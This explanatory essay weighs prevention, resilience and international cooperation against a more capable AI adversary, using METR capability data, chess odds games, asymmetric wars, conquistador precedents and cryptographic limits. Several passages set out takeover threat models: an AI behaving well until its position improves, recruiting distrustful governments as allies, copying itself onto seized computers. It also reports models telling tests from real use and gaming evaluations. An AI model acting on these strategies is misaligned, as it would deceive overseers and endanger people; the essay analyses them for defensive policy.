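# Defence Against a More Capable Adversary: Resilience, Prevention and the Case for International Cooperation on AI

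## The question and the terms it needs

Defence against a more capable adversary is the problem, in AI safety and security policy, of what a society should do if AI systems, or people who use them, become much better than their opponents at skills that decide a conflict, such as planning, research and hacking. Security usually means protecting likely targets and repairing the damage when protection fails. Both may fail against a strong enough opponent, so some researchers conclude that it would be safer to prevent such an opponent from arising, which states might only manage together. Some go further and think that only a decision not to build the most capable systems will work. Others expect stronger defences and good recovery to be enough.

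Suppose a hostile AI agent (a program that plans and carries out actions on computers by itself) finds 300 usable flaws a week in a country's software, and the country's defenders can repair 200. After ten weeks, the agent has 1,000 unrepaired flaws it can use. In general, if the agent finds *f* flaws a week and the defenders repair *r*, the number of unrepaired flaws grows by *f* − *r* each week.

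The country could have acted before the agent existed. Prevention means stopping a dangerous system or capability from existing or from reaching those who would misuse it. Here, it would have meant that nobody trained the model the agent runs on, or that the developer guarded the model well enough to prevent its theft. Either way, *f* would have stayed at the level human attackers can reach.

A country can also prepare in case the agent does come to exist. Hardening means strengthening likely targets in advance so that attacks on them require more resources or fail. For example, a hospital can disconnect machines that don't need the internet, and software makers can rewrite old code in languages that rule out whole classes of error, which leaves fewer flaws to exploit. Once an attack is under way, the country depends on response, which means detecting the attack, containing it and removing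 its cause. Staff might notice strange traffic, cut off part of the network and delete the agent's copies.

Resilience is the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to a harm once it has begun. A hospital that can work from paper for a week, and that keeps backups where the agent cannot reach them, is resilient even if its response is slow. These terms overlap somewhat, since a hospital buys its backups in advance, much as it would buy hardening. Prevention is more distinct, because hardening, response and resilience all presuppose that the adversary exists.

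### Who the adversary is

In this debate, an adversary is an agent that works against the defenders and adapts to what they do. It may be an AI system acting outside human control or a group of people with a much stronger AI than the defenders have. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes loss of control as a malfunction and attacks by people as malicious use. The report is a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries. Under malicious use, it reports growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks.

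The distinction matters in practice because people who command a strong AI have lives and property that a state can threaten, while an AI system outside human control may have nothing comparable to lose, though it does need chips and electricity. The distinction matters little for protecting the hospital's server, because the same exploit works whoever sends it.

Either adversary is dangerous because of the capability gap, which is how far it exceeds the defenders in planning, research, hacking, persuasion and speed. This gap is distinct from resources, since a small group with a very capable AI could have a large gap in its favour and almost no money. The gap also depends on the defenders' tools. An AI that outclasses every human programmer has no great advantage in hacking over defenders who run an equally good one.

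Unlike an accident or a natural disaster, an adversary adapts to the defences it faces. Engineers can design a sea wall from records of past storms because raising the wall does not make the next storm higher. An adversary would look for a low section or wait until the maintenance crew was away, so the frequency of past attacks is much less useful for predicting future ones.

Backup systems have the same problem. Suppose a power grid has two independent control centres, each with a 1% chance of being out of action on a given day. The chance that both are down by accident is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. But an attacker who knows that the grid needs only one of them will target both on the same day, so the operators can't estimate the risk from an attack by multiplying the two probabilities.

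AI developers already face a mild version of this when they test their models. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. But defenders can also influence an adversary in ways they cannot influence a storm. They can deter it if it has something to lose, bargain with it if it wants something, or feed it false information.

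An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that the people responsible for it did not intend. People can correct or switch off a misaligned system that they still control, so misalignment need not end badly. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that spread across thousands of servers and that nobody could remove would qualify, even if it killed no one.

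Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "loss of control" to mean a worse event, in which AI disempowers humanity and extinction is the likely result. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development. Anyone comparing estimates of the probability of "loss of control" has to check which event each estimate covers, because the milder one could happen much more easily.

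A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans in nearly every field that matters for gaining power. Barnett and Scher define it slightly more strictly, as a system that substantially surpasses humanity in every strategically relevant activity. An adversary can be dangerous with far less capability than that, like the agent in the example, which beats the defenders at one task.

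### The argument

With these terms the argument takes five steps:

1. An adversary may come to exceed human capability.
2. Defence and recovery would then be unreliable.
3. Prevention therefore carries more weight than it does against ordinary threats.
4. Prevention fails if any actor capable of building the dangerous system opts out.
5. States should therefore cooperate to prevent it.

The unreliability of defence is not enough to justify giving prevention more weight. The expected loss is *p* × *q* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the adversary arises, *q* is the chance that defence and recovery fail once it has, and *L* is the loss if they do. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.9, which are again invented figures. A defence programme that lowers *q* to 0.8 cuts the expected loss by a ninth, while a prevention programme that lowers *p* to 0.1 cuts it by half. But if the money for defence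 could lower *q* to 0.3, it would cut the loss by two thirds and be the better purchase. The argument for prevention therefore depends on defence being hard to improve and prevention being achievable through policy, as well as on defence probably failing.

Barnett and Scher doubt that investment in defensive technology can keep up, because some emerging technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is more hopeful, and gives this hope as one reason for automating AI research. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), it argues that more capable and aligned systems could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents.

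The danger of opting out is also not enough to establish the case for cooperation, because states have other options. A single state could try to build the strongest AI first and then stop everyone else, or rivals could hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher judge a national race for dominance unacceptably dangerous, and they think mutual sabotage stays stable only while rivals can monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Someone who rates those alternatives more highly could accept every earlier step of the argument and still reject cooperation.

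Timing is also a problem, because prevention has to come before the adversary exists, so governments would be acting on a forecast. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. How much the argument still relies on a forecast depends on what AI can already do.

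### How capable AI is now

The best-known measure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Evaluators time skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then give the same tasks to AI agents. A fitted curve gives an agent's chance of success for each length of task in human time, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent can work alone.

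OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR first listed in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks gave no reliable measurements above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. AI is very strong in both coding and mathematics. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and AI has since gone far beyond competition problems.

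Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so the jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. METR's curve therefore overstates early progress more than recent progress. A bigger worry is that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR itself warns that agents do worse on messier work.

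Evidence from inside companies supports this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines where coding agents speed up the company's research and where they remain uneven. Udinmwen's report on the study, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), says that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. If agents succeed at slightly less than half of these research tasks, their 50% horizon on that work is probably a few hours at most.

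*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches a harsher conclusion by requiring 80% reliability. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. According to Naam, that is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which are therefore about 12 and 9 minutes of real work. The comparison is fragile because if a fifth of the jobs that staff give an agent are impossible for anyone, no model can exceed 80% at any task length. Naam acknowledges impossible tasks as one of the objections. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports the general direction. Hong tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall capability index, on actual tasks at that research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

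Models are weakest where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, however, newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

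AI is strongest at tasks whose results can be checked, such as finding software flaws, where an exploit either works or doesn't. Running a long campaign against defenders who change their methods takes much more judgement. The agent in the opening example could therefore surpass its opponents at finding ways in well before it surpassed them at using what it found.

The rate of change is harder to determine than the level. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up on one task. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict unseen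 text from the company's own code. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Because the test text is code, the result may be less informative about other subjects.

The broadest estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several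 ways.

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the gains could compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation on that assumption leads to superintelligence within a year. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption, because a bottleneck in computing power or research judgement would stop the compounding. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company's target is to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

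## What an advantage in capability is worth

A defender who is less capable than the attacker may still have more resources. If an AI system turned against its operators tomorrow, people would still own the power stations, the factories and the armies. Whether that would save them depends on how far resources can make up for lower capability. Nobody has measured this for a conflict with an AI, but chess players have measured it in their game, and historians and political scientists have argued about it for wars.

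### Skill on the Elo scale

Chess players measure skill with the Elo rating, a number that rises when a player does better than expected against other rated players and falls when the player does worse. Only the gap between two ratings matters for predicting a game. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, the stronger side's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A 400-point rating gap raises the stronger player's expected score to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and an 800-point gap raises it to 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten, so the weaker player's expected score falls quickly but never reaches zero.

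Very occasionally the small remainder turns up. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) presents a game in which a young Thai player, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, beat the elite grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. Against an opponent at 2700, roughly where the elite begins, the formula gives an 1858-rated player 0.8% of the points. (Young players often improve faster than their ratings, so the real gap was probably smaller.)

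Chess engines are further above the best humans than most grandmasters are above good club players. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, gives the engine Stockfish 14 an estimated rating of 3549 and Magnus Carlsen, the top human, 2853. Carlsen could therefore expect about two points from 100 games against Stockfish. titotal, who is rated roughly 1100, could expect to win one game in 1.3 million, although the rating formula is crude for so large a gap because nobody plays enough such games to check it.

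A small chance of winning is worth more to a side that can survive losing and try again. A player with a 1% chance of winning each game has a 63% chance of winning at least one game in 100. The same arithmetic applies to an attacker that can keep trying after repeated failures, but it does not help defenders who would not survive their first defeat.

### Chess with pieces missing

A strong chess player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without a piece. The results of such games can be used to measure the value of a piece in rating points. If a player who would normally lose almost every game scores evenly when the opponent starts without a knight, the knight is worth the whole gap between their ratings.

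titotal tried this against Stockfish. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing the games were about even, but with a rook missing titotal needed around 50 games to get a single win, and with only a knight missing titotal lost every time. The winning method was to exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight or bishop three, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30. After each side had lost its knights and bishops, the count was 27 against 18, so an advantage of 30% had become one of 50%, with fewer pieces left to set traps.

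titotal concluded that enough resources can beat almost any amount of intelligence. But Stockfish was a poor test of that, because it looks for the best move against an opponent who replies perfectly. In a position that is lost against perfect replies, it has little reason to prefer the moves that a human would find hardest to answer. Its training also contained nothing like a starting position without a queen.

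The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, have since trained versions for odds games. According to an article on the chess site Lichess, these versions avoid exchanges even when that makes their position objectively worse. Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about engines, considers keeping up the tension much more important in odds chess than playing the best moves, and adds that the engine often has to give up even more material to create winning chances.

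Specialised training made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches in 2024 in which Leela played without a knight against grandmasters with almost identical ratings. In March, David Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 against an ordinary network with adjusted settings, in the games with three minutes a player and two extra seconds a move. In December, Awonder Liang scored 2 out of 10 against a specialised network at the same speed. By the Elo formula, Leela had gained over 400 points in nine months while still playing without a knight, though the figure is very rough because there were so few games.

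Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds bots, has reported many of the later results. The knight-odds scores below come from his *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and from a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. The others come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

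| Leela starts without | Human side | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Joel Benjamin (2473) | 60 min + 30 s a move | 3.5 of 8 (44%) |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s a move | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| A rook | Players in Jerusalem (average 2166) | 90 min + 30 s a move | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 (average 2714) | 3 min + 2 s a move | 44.5 of 59 (75%) |
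| Its queen, with the human missing a knight | Jeffery Xiong (over 2700 in blitz) | 3 min + 1 s a move | 14 of 34 (41%) |

Nakamura is among the best fast players in the world, and did better than most. Other players in the top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games at knight odds, without a win. When Nakamura later tried rook odds, the larger handicap helped less than he expected, and the engine won 9.5 to 4.5 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Several grandmasters tried the queen-for-knight challenge, and only Xiong came out ahead.

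Material still matters a great deal. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates from the Jerusalem games that a player rated about 2600 would score 50% against Leela at knight odds in slow chess. If Leela at full strength is about as good as Stockfish 14, the same player would score 0.4% in a normal game, so the knight is worth roughly 950 rating points. A rook is worth perhaps 200 more.

But the same piece is worth much less to a weaker player. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a player at 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. A resource helps only someone who can use it, and titotal had trouble at rook odds for a similar reason, since a rook starts in a corner and often does nothing until late in the game. Much of humanity's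 advantage over an AI would also be hard to bring into play. Armies and electricity companies could do a lot of damage to a system that runs in data centres, provided someone notices in time and has the authority to use them.

Thinking time also matters. At rook odds, Leela performed at a grandmaster's rating of 2909 in three-minute games and a master's rating of 2321 in slow ones, although it moved quickly in both. The extra time was therefore worth about 600 rating points to the humans, or well over half a knight. Even with that time, nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%. An attack at machine speed would put human defenders in a position closer to the three-minute games.

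A safety margin based on titotal's experiment would have been far too small. In that experiment, an amateur could easily beat Stockfish with an extra queen. The Leela Chess Zero project now estimates that a human needs to be close to international master strength just to break even at queen odds in fast games. Humans needed more resources to hold off an engine once it had been trained to play without its queen. Defenders who have tested an AI only on ordinary work could likewise underestimate the margin they need.

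Humans also improve with practice. A writer on Lichess found that the chess engine Leela doesn't avoid sharp, well-studied openings when it starts without a knight, so a patient player may find a winning line by trial and error. Defenders could learn in a similar way if they had a contained copy of the adversary to practise against, though a system that recognised the exercise might behave differently.

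### What the chessboard leaves out

Both chess players can see the whole board and know that the game has started, they take turns, and neither can add a new kind of piece. An attacker outside chess has none of these restrictions, so it can prepare in secret, strike before the defender knows there is a conflict, and look for methods the defender has never considered. titotal accepts that secret information, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side.

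Perhaps the biggest difference from chess is that a hostile AI could use its skill to gain resources. Leela cannot add Nakamura's pieces to its own side, but a hostile AI could steal money, hire people who don't know whom they are working for, or take over computers and run more copies of itself on them. If copies of the agent in the opening example found more flaws, they could take over more computers, so the defenders' initial advantage would shrink the longer they left the agent alone.

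This is also why titotal considers it so important to catch a rogue AI early. All the world's militaries could then unite against it while it still depended on humans for electricity and servers. None of the games above has a handicap that large. One objection is that a capable AI would know this too, and would behave well until its position had improved. Humans would then have the early advantage without knowing that it was time to use it.

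### Predicting the result without the moves

In the chapter "We'd Lose" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people who play a much stronger opponent can confidently predict that they will lose without being able to predict how. They think humanity would likewise lose to a superintelligence, even though nobody can describe its plan. The chapter's companion page, *Resources for Chapter 6*, lists related questions from the book, including how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone.

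Another essay, *AI can win a conflict against us*, explains why the moves are unpredictable. Anyone who could reliably predict Carlsen's moves would be as good as Carlsen. So if a sceptic asks for the exact plan, nobody could provide it even if the danger were real, and the lack of an answer is not much evidence of safety.

Humanity's eight billion people may not make up for an adversary's advantage in capability. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's chess grandmasters working together against DeepMind's AlphaZero, with a full day for each move. Its author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero. Nobody has run the experiment, but the bet seems reasonable, because a committee of grandmasters would find few good moves that its best member would miss.

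However, the chess prediction can be confident because ratings draw on millions of games that people and engines have played from the same starting position. There is no such record for conflicts between humanity and AI, and the odds games show that the starting position can matter as much as the players. In titotal's first game, the stronger-player argument would have wrongly predicted an easy win for Stockfish without its queen, though the same prediction for Leela would have been right. One cannot tell which game a conflict with AI would resemble without knowing both the gap in capability and the handicap. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the defenders' failure to imagine an attack proves little, but they need a separate argument that the gap would be large enough to overcome humans' initial advantages.

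In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is only one source of it. Modern humans have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. This weakens a common comparison, which *AI can win a conflict against us* also uses, between humans facing a superintelligence and chimpanzees facing humans. A few clever people without tools would not rule over many chimpanzees for long. But an AI would not have to start without tools, since it learns from much of what humans have written down and can use any computer it gets into.

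They also consider games misleading because chess rewards fast and accurate calculation, which humans lack. They expect AI to be no meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. If they are right, an AI would have a smaller advantage in politics than in chess. But an adversary doesn't need to be better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish wrongly evaluates as winning, yet the engine still beats every human.

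The need for experiments is a stronger objection. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades because each round of learning had to happen on real roads, where mistakes could kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever new knowledge requires tests on people or organisations. This partly assumes that society would refuse to let AI experiment freely, but a hostile AI would not seek permission. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and machines to arrive, and each experiment would risk detection. Delay protects defenders much less in computer security, where AI is already strong, because an attacker can copy a program and test an exploit on it thousands of times in private.

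Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also count on people having their own AI to defend themselves with, which helps only if those systems are good enough and trustworthy.

### Wars between unequal sides

Wars provide evidence of what a material advantage is worth outside the rules of a game. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had at least five times the other's material power, measured by armed forces and population. The stronger side won about 71% of them. In chess, that score would correspond to a rating gap of only about 155 points, so a fivefold advantage in soldiers and population is worth less than one might think.

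An advantage in capability has also become less reliable. The stronger side won 88% of asymmetric wars in the first half of the nineteenth century, but only 45% from 1950 onwards. Arreguín-Toft attributes this to the strategies the two sides chose. A direct strategy is meant to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare or attacks on civilians, is meant to break its will to fight. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides chose the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when one fought directly and the other indirectly.

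These shares don't prove that the choice of strategy decided the wars. Commanders choose guerrilla warfare when they have suitable terrain, a friendly population or a foreign supplier, all of which would help them whatever strategy they chose. Weak countries that expect to be crushed may also give in without a fight, which keeps them out of the data. And Arreguín-Toft measured material power, not intelligence, so the weaker sides that won were not necessarily the cleverer ones.

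In the early stages of a conflict, an AI would probably be the materially weaker side. It would have good reason to avoid a direct fight, and the historical record suggests that this can work. But weaker sides usually win by making the stronger side tired of fighting. The United States could leave Vietnam and remain a great power, whereas humanity would have nowhere to withdraw to. It would therefore have much more reason to keep fighting, if it understood what the fight was about.

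If humans later became the weaker side, the success of guerrillas should give them little reassurance. Guerrillas have often outlasted invaders that had voters at home, had limited interest in the war and wanted to keep the country usable. An AI might have none of these constraints. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* gives the crude example of an AI that makes the air unbreathable, which would harm humans enormously and might barely affect the AI. The essay adds that an attacker's advantage need not last to be decisive. States have often conquered others during a temporary lead, and the conquered did not benefit when that lead later disappeared.

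### Small forces and large empires

The Spanish conquistador Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro used 168 men to capture the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who ruled perhaps ten million people. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that small groups with modest advantages in technology and experience have taken over whole regions, so an AI might do the same without being overwhelmingly superior.

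Historians disagree about how small the conquering forces were. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) stresses the role of Indigenous allies and disease. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities fought alongside Cortés, many for their own reasons, and smallpox had killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population before the final siege. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother, and an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572. On this account, the Spaniards won by joining or exploiting local wars, rather than by defeating empires with a few hundred men.

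This correction is not very comforting when applied to AI. It attributes the conquest to recruiting allies rather than to superior weapons, and an AI could also look for allies among its opponents. Rival governments and companies already distrust each other. Some might accept a powerful AI's help against the others, as the Tlaxcalans accepted Spanish help against the Aztecs, and find out too late what they had agreed to. The AI would not need to be exceptionally persuasive, because it would be offering them something they already wanted.

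The advantage the Spaniards got from disease is harder to apply to AI. They brought smallpox without planning to, and had some immunity to it from childhood exposure. An AI would be immune to any human disease, but it would have to obtain or make one deliberately, which would require laboratories and people or machines to work in them.

Cortés could also feed his men from the land they took and get reinforcements by sea. An AI in its early stages would run on chips its opponents own and electricity they supply, and it would lose a great deal if they switched off the right data centres. It would depend on them less as it gained willing helpers or reliable robots.

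## Limits that bind even a superintelligence

A superintelligence would have to obey mathematics and physics, just as even the strongest chess engine cannot move a rook diagonally. Defenders might therefore be able to build safeguards that hold without anyone having to outthink it. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, propose this as a hypothesis. They think safeguards based on fundamental limits could be strong enough to give effective security against the most capable AI, though they do not expect perfect defence.

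Hardly anyone disputes that such limits exist. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider it unlikely that AI will stop near human intelligence, but they add that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Even an ideal learner, for example, can extract only so much from a given amount of data. The dispute is about whether such limits would help a defender. A hostile AI could not send signals faster than light, but that limit would not protect a hospital from attack.

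### Building security on limits

Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow four terms from security engineering. A primitive is a building block grounded in mathematics or physics, such as a cipher. A protocol defines how primitives work together, such as the steps two computers follow to prove their identities and agree on a key. Practices are the real-world rules that keep a protocol safe and usable, such as replacing keys regularly and never photographing them. A threat model describes what the attacker can do, and might assume that the attacker can read all the traffic but cannot enter the building.

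The threat model matters most here, because no system is secure against an attacker with unspecified powers. We can judge whether a safeguard would stop a superintelligence only if we specify what the superintelligence can do.

The candidate primitives come from earlier RAND work. Geist and Moon's *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025) offers a preliminary framework for identifying limits on very advanced AI, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater draw three kinds of limit from this line of research.

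Computational complexity describes how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of possible keys. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need roughly ten trillion years to try them all.

Information theory concerns what anyone can learn from the data they have. If Alice flips a coin in a closed room and tells nobody the result, an AI outside the room can think about it for a century and still have only a 50% chance of guessing it correctly.

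The third kind of limit concerns physical action. A program cannot turn a hand-operated valve itself, so it would have to find a robot or persuade a person to do it.

Complexity is the most controversial of the three limits. *Complexity no Bar to AI* criticises the argument that AI will stay weak because many problems need impossible amounts of computing as they get larger. Among other things, the argument ignores additional resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that hardness results mostly concern methods that solve every instance of a problem, whereas a particular instance may have a shortcut. For example, a delivery company needs a good route for tomorrow, not a method that works on every possible road map.

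These are good reasons not to expect complexity to keep AI weak in general. They apply less to cryptography, because the defender chooses the problem the attacker must solve. Alice can pick her key at random from a family of problems for which nobody knows a shortcut, though she usually cannot prove that none exists.

Limits also constrain the defenders. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. Imagine a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and does harm only if the calculation finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such a program was harmful could also tell whether any calculation would ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. This rules out only a checker that works on every program. Defenders could still refuse to run anything they cannot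 check, but they would also refuse many harmless programs.

### From stored keys to the one-time pad

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with a message from Alice to Bob that an AI adversary, AIvan, wants to intercept. They repeatedly assume that AIvan is more capable, and the defenders add a control each time.

AIvan first looks for stored keys. If Alice keeps her key in a file on a connected computer, AIvan can break into the computer and read her messages without attacking the cipher. So Alice and Bob move their keys offline, and AIvan now needs a physical route to the keys.

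An offline computer can still leak information, because its circuits give off faint radio waves that vary with what it is doing. A nearby receiver can sometimes recover a cryptographic key from these waves. Faraday shielding, a conducting enclosure around the machine, blocks most of them.

AIvan can also record the encrypted message on its way to Bob and try to break the encryption mathematically. A large enough quantum computer would break most of the public-key encryption people have relied on for decades. Alice and Bob therefore adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are based on mathematical problems that no known quantum method solves quickly.

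By the end of the scenario, AIvan is inventing new physics, so Alice and Bob cannot safely assume that any particular mathematical problem will stay hard for it. They then fall back on a one-time pad, a list of random numbers as long as the message, which they share in advance and use only once.

### Secrecy with and without a proof

Suppose Alice wants to send the order FIRE. She numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and shifts each letter forward by the next number on the pad, starting again at A when she passes Z. With the pad 12, 3, 20, 9, FIRE becomes RLLN. Bob has the same pad and shifts the letters back.

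AIvan sees RLLN and can try all 456,976 possible pads. The pad 10, 23, 0, 10 turns RLLN into HOLD, but every other four-letter word also has a pad that produces it. All pads are equally likely, so trying them gives AIvan a list of every possible message and no reason to prefer any of them.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the general proof in 1949. For a message of *n* letters there are 26^*n* equally likely pads, and exactly one of them turns a given message *m* into a given ciphertext *c*. The probability of seeing *c* is therefore 26^(−*n*) whatever the message was, and by Bayes' rule

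P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*).

AIvan learns nothing about the content by intercepting the ciphertext. The proof does not depend on AIvan's intelligence or computing power, so it holds even against a superintelligence.

Shannon's proof assumes that the pad is random, secret and never used twice. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains how uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until no level of intelligence could predict visible motion, and hardware can turn this kind of noise into random numbers. Secrecy and single use depend on people. In the 1940s, Soviet manufacturers broke the single-use condition by duplicating some pages of one-time pads, and American codebreakers in the Venona project used the repetition to read parts of about 3,000 messages.

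The pad also doesn't prevent tampering. If AIvan can alter messages in transit and guesses that this one is FIRE, it can shift RLLN by the difference between FIRE and HOLD without learning the pad. Bob then receives TRFM, decrypts it with the correct pad and reads HOLD. Alice and Bob can prevent this with an authentication code that has a similar proof, but it uses more shared random numbers. They also have to deliver enough pad for every future message by a secure route, which is why banks and websites don't encrypt data this way.

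Ordinary encryption uses a short key to protect a large amount of data, which is convenient. But usually only one key turns a long ciphertext into sensible text, so an attacker with unlimited time could find it by trying every key. Security then depends on no other method being much faster. Nobody has proved this for the encryption in everyday use, and a general proof would also prove that P differs from NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

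Assumptions of this kind can be wrong even after decades. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, implies that the work of solving 3-SAT, a standard kind of logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same day in October 2026 that their models had refuted it. However, Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10,000 variables. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write such a puzzle down, and the puzzles that people actually solve are as hard as before. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the result also does not make P equal to NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

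### HAWK

HAWK, which mattered more in practice, had lost much of its strength three months earlier. It is a post-quantum digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. Its international design team included researchers at Leiden University, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

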